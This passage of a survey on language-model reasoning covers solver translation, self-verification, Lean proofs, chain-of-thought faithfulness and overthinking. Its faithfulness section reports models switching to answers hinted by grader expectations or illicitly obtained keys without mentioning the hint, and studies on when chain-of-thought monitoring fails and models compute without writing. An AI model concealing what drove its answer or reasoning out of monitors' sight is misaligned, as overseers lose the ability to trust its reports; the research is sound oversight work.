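| What Harry did | Reads(Harry, Walden), Book(Walden), Person(Harry) | Reads(Harry, Walden) |
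| The conclusion | Gains(Harry, Knowledge) | The same |

With the complete translation, Prover9 can substitute Harry for x and Walden for y. The facts then meet all three conditions of the rule, so the answer is "true". With the model's translation, the facts meet only one condition, and Prover9 returned "uncertain". That answer is correct for the formulas it received, because they don't include the facts that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book. The text does call *Walden* a book, but the model left that out. The other missing fact is so obvious that the text never mentions it.

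On ProofWriter, whose logic questions are computer-generated, GPT-4 scored 98.3 percent with the prover, 26 points more than with a chain of thought. Olausson and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the formulas and then judge the conclusion without the prover. It did no better this way than when it answered directly, so the gain came from the prover and not from restating the problem in logic. On FOLIO, whose questions experts wrote in more varied language, GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent with the prover and 75.3 percent with a chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

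*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used several solvers for different kinds of question. If errors in a translation kept the solver from running, the system used a chain of thought instead. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Questions | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA: rules about fictional characters | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
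| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction: putting objects in order | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT: law school admission tests | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The solvers apply their rules exactly, so the last column mostly measures how well GPT-4 translated. On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, but about one in six led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 did much better there when it reasoned in English. On the law school questions, two-thirds of the translations didn't run.

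When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the solver's error messages, it repaired some of the broken translations. The share of FOLIO translations that ran rose from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy among those that ran did not improve. Error messages can identify faulty grammar but not a misread sentence. In one case, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote Dan > Eve. The formula is well-formed, so the solver could not detect the mistake. Such a mistake is worse than the one about Harry because it can produce a definite wrong answer instead of "uncertain".

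The same approach works for planning. In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a human expert writes the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. GPT-4 translates the initial state and the goal into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and the planner Fast Downward searches for a plan. This combination found a shortest plan for 90 percent of 20 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 on its own found a valid plan for 30 percent and a shortest plan for 15 percent.

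The prompt had to include an example of a translated problem. Without one, the method solved no problems in any of seven kinds of planning task. In one such attempt, GPT-4's translation did not state that the bottom block was on the table. Since the translation didn't place the block on another block either, no planner could have moved it.

Reasoning models have since weakened the case for translating. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on calendar scheduling, meeting planning, trip planning and logic puzzles. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and task, the model did worse when it wrote a program to find the answer than when it solved the problem itself.

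Each model could revise its program up to five times if the program crashed or found no solution. But this did not catch programs that returned a wrong solution. Amonkar and colleagues traced most of these failures to misstated constraints, such as writing 9:16 for a meeting time that should have been 9:18. In other cases, DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem in its chain of thought and then wrote a program that merely contained the answer. Such a program has no constraints to inspect, so translating the problem loses its main advantage.

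### Proposing and checking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe language models as a "pseudo System 1" in their position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, and object to using them only to translate problems for a solver. A solver accepts only problems that fit its formal language, whereas a language model can suggest plans for almost anything. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan and several critics examine it. A controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan or the limit on rounds is reached. The correctness critics must be sound, but a language model can critique style.

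This method solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems and 70 percent of Logistics problems when a validator gave the model feedback on its plans for up to 15 rounds. When the names in Blocksworld were changed, it solved only about 10 percent, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

A language model might also check its own answers, which would make the outside program unnecessary. For many problems, checking an answer takes a program far less work than finding one. Kambhampati and his co-authors doubt that this difference helps a language model, because they think it mostly retrieves approximate answers from its training data.

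*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this with graph colouring. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. The task is to give each point one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. A program can check a colouring by looking at each line once.

GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small graphs correctly at the first attempt. When it criticised its own colourings and tried again for up to 15 rounds, only one final answer was correct. It had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but it never recognised one as correct. In 39 cases it reported clashes that did not exist and replaced the colouring. The other correct colouring was kept because the rounds had run out. With a program as the critic, nearly 40 percent of the final answers were correct.

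A follow-up by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also tested models on the Game of 24 and Blocksworld. It reports 2 percent, not 1, for self-criticised graph colouring. In the last three columns, a program decides when to stop.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 criticises itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 separate guesses |
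|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with new names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier. Their results support this for three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, so GPT-4 seems to have used that information.

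Self-criticism also helped in Blocksworld while ruining graph colouring. A little arithmetic explains why. Let a be the chance that a proposal is right, t the share of right proposals that the critic accepts, and f the share of wrong proposals that it accepts. If the model keeps proposing until the critic accepts something, then

chance that an accepted answer is right = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

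Checking answers helps only if the verifier accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In a separate test of 500 colourings, GPT-4 accepted 4.2 percent of the right ones and 6.5 percent of the wrong ones. If 16 percent of proposed colourings are right, one that GPT-4 accepts has only an 11 percent chance of being right, so its approval was worse than no check at all. For Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 accepted 84.5 percent of the right ones and 18.6 percent of the wrong ones. If 40 percent of proposed plans are right, an accepted plan should have a 75 percent chance of being right. The measured score was lower, at 55 percent, probably because this calculation treats all problems as equally hard. A sound verifier accepts only right answers.

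### Can newer models check themselves?

GPT-4 did poorly partly because of how the experimenters asked for criticism. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro go through its own plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and working out the resulting state. Without any outside verifier, its score on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8 to 89.3 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68 to 89.5 percent, but a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve in Blocksworld.

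This experiment shows that a language model can do a validator's job fairly well if it writes out the steps. The prompt still had to contain the actions with their preconditions and effects, so the method replaces the checking program but still needs the formal rules.

Models trained to reason may have less to gain from a separate check. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion weights. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the verifier had accepted it. The benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two families with the strongest reasoning, self-checking added almost nothing.

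Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another explanation is that the models tend to accept their own wrong answers, which Qwen models did more often after training for reasoning. A model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again when checking, whereas an unrelated model may not.

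Checking also helped more with Sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that there was no reason to expect useful criticism from models unless developers trained them on corrections. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training small models to check their own solutions made them much better at it, and they could also check another model's solutions. GPT-4's failure with coloured graphs is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But a trained checker can still accept a wrong answer, so it is not sound.

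### Choosing between solvers

Booch and colleagues developed their early research questions into a design called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". A fast solver responds first, using only past experience. A controller then either adopts its answer or activates a slow solver that reasons about the problem. According to *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), this choice depends on the fast solver's confidence, the resources available, the resources the slow solver would need, and the expected reward for a correct answer. The slow solver isn't always better, since the fast solver may have plenty of experience with the task.

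In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) applied the design to planning. Their system solved a wider range of problems than leading planners, and they considered its trade-off between time and accuracy acceptable.

In these systems, the slow solver could be a symbolic program. But *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version that uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. SOFAI is therefore an argument for dividing the work between solvers, not for symbolic logic in particular.

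### Agents that write the formal rules

LLM+P needs an expert to describe the possible actions. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave this job to language models too. One model turns the user's request into a full PDDL description, including the actions, and a planner tries to solve it. The model then reads the error logs and calls on specialised agents, which are language models with their own instructions, to repair the description. For example, one agent corrects syntax and another looks for missing constraints. After at most four rounds of repair, a language model translates the plan into English.

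A 2026 revision of the study includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved alone and with the agents and planner.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 → 90.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 → 100 | 96.8 → 97.5 |
| Blocksworld with new names | 33.3 → 100 | 97.0 → 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 → 100 | 97.5 → 97.3 |
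| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 → 85.3 | 93.0 → 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 → 81.3 | 84.4 → 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 → 3.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 |

The first four tasks come from PlanBench. On these, GPT-5.4 gained at least 50 points, while Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 percent either way. Gemini's results show that needing a planner was a limitation of GPT-5.4 rather than of language models in general, at least on problems of this size.

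GPT-5.4 scored surprisingly low on its own. The older GPT-5 solved many far harder tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, in which a validator marked the plans. La Malfa and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare each plan with a reference answer, and it may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. When GPT-5-mini marked the same answers from GPT-5.4 three times, the score for a task varied by up to 12 points. This variation is large enough to explain the small changes on the last three tasks, but not the gains on PlanBench.

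The method can also make results worse. On hard versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it lowered Gemini-3-flash's score from 76 to 68 percent and the older Gemini-2.5-flash's from 78 to 20 percent. A planner guarantees that its plan is correct for the rules it receives, but the plan is little use if the model has described the puzzle wrongly.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is where AI developers use generate-and-check on the largest scale. Lean is a formal language for writing theorems and their proofs, and a program checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The bat-and-ball puzzle gives a very small example. Let x be the price of the ball in cents. One can state the theorem

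if x + (x + 100) = 110, then x = 5

and Lean will accept a short proof of it. It will not accept any proof that x = 10 follows from the same equation. But suppose someone misreads "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1.00". The equation becomes x + 100 = 110, and Lean will accept a proof that the ball costs 10 cents.

Translation can therefore still go wrong, but the risk lies in the definitions and the statement of the theorem. A mathematician has to read these carefully but can leave the proof to the program, even if the proof is thousands of lines long. By contrast, Logic-LM needs a new translation for every question, and often no person reads it.

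In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model guides a search through formal proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. In such a design, the checker also helps find the proof, because the search uses its verdicts to determine whether a path has succeeded.

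The AI proofs of autumn 2026 involved far more computation. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. A finished certificate doesn't show how the checker was used in the search, but the dates of the proof and its formal version sometimes do. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found that proof on October 18 and the Lean version followed the next day, so Lean certified a finished proof and did not guide the search for it.

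The local smoothing proof is strong evidence that difficult reasoning doesn't require a symbolic module at every step. Checkers may still be needed, since OpenAI may have used them to train the models, as DeepSeek used exact rules to train R1-Zero. The Lean version also gave mathematicians a reason to trust the proof before they had worked through it.

### Guarantees and their price

Belle and Marcus argue that progress in AI probably requires combining neural networks with symbolic methods, though they don't think this will be enough. They base their claim that language models consistently struggle with planning on a 2022 study, which newer models have made outdated. They also define combined systems so broadly that a chatbot that runs its own Python code counts as one. Many commercial products include such tools, so it is hard to test whether progress requires combined systems.

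Their argument about guarantees holds up better. A neural network assigns some probability to outputs that break the rules, and more training may lower this probability without making it zero. If a model solves 97 percent of planning problems, a validator can identify the three bad plans in every hundred with very little computation. This is a good reason to add a validator even to a very capable model, particularly where a bad plan could cause damage.

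Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a complete solver, where one exists, is far more efficient than a language model with critics. A solver can also guarantee a shortest plan, which a validator can't do, though finding one may take too long. In a cocktail-mixing task, Liu and colleagues gave the planner 200 seconds per problem, and it found a shortest plan for only 20 percent of the problems. When it didn't have to guarantee the shortest plan, it found a valid one for every problem.

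All of this depends on someone stating the problem correctly, which can be difficult even for people. GPT-5.4's very low scores on trip planning are an example. La Malfa and colleagues found that the benchmark counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. A planner will follow either rule exactly but can't determine which one the traveller meant.

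## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A language model without a solver or checker has only its own written steps to reason with. Suppose it writes x + (x + 100) = 110 for the bat-and-ball puzzle, solves the equation, and concludes that the ball costs 5 cents. The algebra may have produced the answer. Or the model may have learned "5 cents" from a discussion of the puzzle and written the algebra because solutions usually contain some. In that case, writing the algebra was not deliberation, because the answer did not depend on it. Wason and Evans suspected that people did much the same when they justified their choices in the card puzzle.

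Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from earlier work. The definition covers both whether the steps cause the answer and whether they truthfully report what caused it.

Whether written reasoning is true and whether it produces the answer are separate questions. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes an invented case in which a clue gives the answer to a hard problem as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 to the result, and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the arithmetic leads to the answer. Conversely, a model could truthfully write that it remembers the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but that sentence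 would do nothing to produce the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. The chain has to determine the answer, the prompt must not influence the answer except through the chain, and changing the chain has to change the answer. To establish the last condition, an experimenter has to alter the chain rather than just read it.

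### Hints that models don't mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased their prompts, for instance by arranging the solved examples so that the positions of the right answers formed a pattern. Models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention it. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025, using hints that pointed to an answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

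Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions, some from general exams (MMLU) and some from graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Each model answered each question without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Times a model switched to the hinted answer | Hint acknowledged |
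|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Model size explained almost none of the variation. These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same responses gave 82.6 percent overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

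A model that leaves out a hint has given an incomplete report, but its written steps may still have produced the answer, so hint tests are mainly evidence about reporting. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint can influence the small choices a model makes as it reasons. Someone who knows that a professor favours option B may look harder for arguments for it, write down only those, and be persuaded by them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found evidence in small models that unmentioned hints could affect the answer through the written steps. Giving models more room to write also raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 percent.

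### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written steps cause the answer by altering those steps. They used a model with 175 billion weights, whose chains of reasoning were about four sentences long. In one test, they cut a chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model write the rest of the chain again.

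One question states that 30 percent of a population own a television, and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model continued from the mistake and got 6 percent. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent, which shows that the written steps determined the answer in this case.

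The last two columns of the table show how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without → with steps | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
| General exams (MMLU) | 68% → 71% | 12% | 21% |
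| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

On easy science questions, the model could already answer correctly without the written steps, so they made almost no difference. More surprisingly, the steps often changed the answer on logic questions but hardly improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also confirmed Wei and colleagues' finding that rows of dots can't replace real reasoning steps. Rewording the chains didn't reduce accuracy, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from a code hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-weight model did, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions in a single pass.

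Difficulty matters for reasoning models too. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early one could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the model's internal state and from its text. A large gap means that the model keeps writing after its answer is in effect fixed. The gap was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a smaller version of R1 that was asked to find the fastest of five runners. After the first step, the model already gave its final answer a probability of 0.97. It then correctly calculated the runners' speeds over ten more steps, during which the probability never changed by more than 0.03. In another case, Llama 3.1 8B kept the probability of the correct option, 1.58 metres per second, at 0.89 or higher, while its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second.

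A long chain of reasoning can mix steps that affect the answer with steps that barely do. According to *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open reasoning model, had almost no effect on its answer. In some of the steps with little effect, a model appeared to check its own work, which is another reason not to treat every "wait" as a correction. By contrast, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) classed 74 to 88 percent of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini as necessary on five of six tasks, compared with under 18 percent for general-purpose models.

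These step-by-step measurements can miss steps that the model needed. If a chain contains the same result twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, although the model needed one of them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model reading a finished chain tends to copy whatever answer the chain states explicitly. If an experimenter corrupts a middle step but leaves "the answer is D" at the end, the model may answer D even if it needed that step to solve the problem originally. Lanham and colleagues avoided this in their test with mistakes, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the stated answer.

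### Training on the wrong reasoning

Kambhampati's group asked whether the steps need to have anything to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training text for each maze included a record of a standard search algorithm called A*. At each stage, A* explores the cell with the lowest value of

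f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The record lists each cell that the algorithm reaches or finishes with, so a program can check every line of a model's imitation.

The researchers then paired each maze with the record from a different maze, but kept the correct path as the answer. These swapped records looked normal but did not show how to solve the maze they were paired with. The table shows the percentage of correct paths.

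| Training text | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained on mazes without loops, tested on caves | Trained and tested on random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Correct record and path | 79.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Swapped record and path | 83.3 | 11.7 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped records never produced a valid search, yet they did at least as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes much better. Accuracy fell when only some of the records were swapped, which suggests that consistency in the records mattered more than correctness. Reinforcement learning also improved answers without improving the reasoning. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of that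 model's correct paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

The experiment shows that extra text can help a network even if the text has no logical connection to the problem. It does not show that the models trained on correct records ignored those records, because how one network solves the mazes is weak evidence about how another does. On familiar mazes without loops, 97.7 percent of those models' correct paths followed a completely valid record.

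Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, conclude that researchers should stop calling such text reasoning. They accept that it improves answers, and suggest that a model learns to add whatever text makes a correct answer more likely. If T is the task and E the extra text, all that training requires is

P(correct answer given T and E) > P(correct answer given T)

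E can meet this condition without making sense to a person. Their main worry is misplaced trust. In one of their studies, people who were shown a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was right. They recommend checking the answer itself.

They also object to treating a chain's length as a measure of effort. The models wrote longer records when A* needed more steps on familiar mazes, but this connection disappeared on unfamiliar ones. Some models wrote until they ran out of space even on a grid with no walls. In the room-swapping test, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning grew in proportion to the work, so the maze results may not carry over to large models trained on many kinds of text.

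### Tasks that can't be done without the steps

METR responds by treating a chain of thought as a tool for working things out, rather than as a model's account of its own reasoning. If a model can't do a task without a chain of thought, the working should appear in the text.

METR tested whether written reasoning produces the answer by giving models mathematics problems they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue that indirectly gave the answer. In one clue, a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the answer is 4 more than the original length, or 15. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't decipher the clue without writing. The model plausibly left out both its working and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

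The models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues, under the stricter standard that the written reasoning must acknowledge using the clue. The reasoning often included the working but not its source, as in the example of the dream. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and this prompt may have made them more likely to acknowledge doing so.

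*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 11 models. When a hint stated a wrong answer, the models chose that answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it when given no hint. When they had to calculate the hinted answer, the difference was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that this could mean that models can't use a difficult hint silently, or that they are less inclined to use it at all. What counts as difficult also depends on the model. Most needed written steps for hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

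Whether a chain of thought counts as deliberation depends on the question and the model. The same model may work out the answer to a hard question in writing but merely add an explanation to its answer to an easy one, and the two texts can look alike. The best evidence that the steps matter is that the model fails without them and that its answer changes when someone alters them.

### Computation that never reaches the page

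Models also do some planning without writing it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal state represented "rabbit" as a possible last word, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

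The model had therefore selected the rhyme in advance and picked the earlier words to lead up to it, although it produces only one token at a time. This is planning on a small scale, since a rhyme a few words ahead requires far less sequential work than tracking a thousand room swaps.

Models can also make decisions before they start to reason in writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal states of reasoning models. In some cases, the classifier could predict whether a model would call an outside tool before the model wrote any reasoning. Pushing these states toward the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the model's chain of thought often contained a justification for the new decision rather than an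 argument against it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

Some researchers want models to do more of their reasoning without words. Normally, a transformer reduces its final list of numbers, or vector, to a single token before the next pass. A method called Coconut feeds the vector itself back into the network. Like a written token, each vector adds another pass through the layers, but it can carry much more information, and people can't read it.

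Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether this hidden reasoning should have a separate network. In the design they studied, a language model serves as System 1 and a second network as System 2. The language model reads the problem, the second network turns the model's internal state into a set of vectors, and the model uses these vectors to write the answer. As a control, the researchers gave a single network the same number of extra vectors, learned during training. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K word problems.

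| Design | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 (0.6 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, training only the second | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| The same, with the second network feeding every layer of the first | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Two networks trained together | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| One network with extra vectors | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not tested |

Training the two networks together worked much better than training only the second. But a single network with about half as many weights did as well as the jointly trained pair on Qwen-3 and came fairly close on GPT-2. Adding more vectors rarely helped. The vectors mostly carried overlapping information, so there was little sign that each handled a different part of the problem.

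Coda-Forno and colleagues then added a penalty that forced the vectors apart. On a puzzle that asks for a target number from four given numbers (for example, 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65), accuracy with 16 vectors rose from 51.1 to 62.6 percent. The penalty didn't help on GSM8K and made the networks worse at predicting ordinary text. The second network, though called System 2, did not deliberate in these experiments, but the models were very small and larger ones might divide the work better.

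## When should a system reason slowly instead of answering at once?

Written reasoning takes time and money whether or not it changes the answer, because AI companies charge for every token a model writes and the user has to wait for all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, costs $30 per million output tokens, according to the news report *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In an experiment with very easy questions, models trained to reason wrote answers of 578 tokens, while other models wrote answers of 42 tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price, 1,000 of the longer answers would cost $17.34, and 1,000 of the shorter ones would cost $1.26.

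### Overthinking easy questions

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, compiled S1-Bench, a set of 422 questions in English and Chinese. They kept a question only if small language models without reasoning answered it correctly in all 30 attempts. These small models wrote 42 tokens per answer on average. The 28 reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 578, almost 14 times as many.

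The difference in token use was largest for simple instructions, such as giving a word or sentence of a certain length. In English, the small models used 8 tokens for these and the reasoning models used 673. The reasoning models usually found an acceptable answer quickly but then kept exploring the many alternatives.

Most of the larger reasoning models still got over 99 percent of the questions right. Some small ones did much worse, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 81.5 percent. In one case, a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it after too much checking. However, the comparison favors ordinary models, because the researchers chose questions that those models always got right. A reasoning model could at best match them. Writing more also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B was right in every attempt on 97 percent of the questions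 with reasoning, and on 96 to 98 percent without it. The other small models' low scores may therefore have more to do with how their developers trained them than with how much they wrote.

Many reasoning models began by writing that a question looked simple, but 18 of 23 models wrote longer answers to the questions they had called easy than their average. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell easy questions from hard ones using a model's internal state just after it had read the question. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the classifier labelled 28 percent of the easiest problems and 91 percent of the hardest as difficult. Some of the information needed to decide how long to reason is therefore available before the model writes anything.

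### Training a model towards either style

Overthinking wastes tokens, and a slow style could also make answers worse. To test this, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a considered one. One question asks whether you find it hard to move away from the first deal you see when booking travel. The intuitive answer is that you compare everything with that first offer, and the considered answer is to look at more options. The researchers adjusted the answers to be about equally long so that a model couldn't learn to choose by length.

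They then trained one copy of a model to prefer the intuitive answers and another to prefer the considered ones, and gave both copies standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Original model | Trained towards fast answers | Trained towards slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub: adding and subtracting | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq: problems with one equation | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
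| GSM8K: grade-school word problems | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 84.0 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| Following coin flips | 94.2 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| CSQA: common sense | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA: common sense | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that slow answers are better for arithmetic and symbolic tasks, and fast ones for common sense. The results for arithmetic are fairly convincing. The slow model's results on symbolic tasks are mixed, since it gained 2.2 points on the letter task and lost 0.4 on the coin task. The fast model's gains on common sense are only 1.4 and 0.7 points. With about 1,200 questions in CSQA, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The slow model's loss of 6.7 points on StrategyQA is larger, but it shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers used a different training method.

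The slow model also used words such as "might" and "possibly" more often, and assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote. On common-sense questions, the fast model reached a definite answer sooner. Seven more models, trained on mixtures of fast and slow answers, fell between these two, and accuracy changed steadily with the mixture. A developer could therefore choose an intermediate mixture, but one fixed mixture is unlikely to suit both arithmetic and common-sense questions.

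### Effort levels and learned switches

The simplest solution is to let the user choose how much the system reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, has a "max" reasoning level. But the user then has to guess how hard a question is, and a little reasoning can produce a worse answer than none.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, limited the reasoning of four open models to between 128 and 2,048 tokens per question. With a limit of 128, DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7 percent without reasoning to 56.3 percent, presumably because the limit cut its reasoning short. Higher limits raised accuracy in all four models but could also make a model overconfident. With up to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2 to 75.6 percent, while its average confidence in its answers rose from 81.4 to 97.4 percent.

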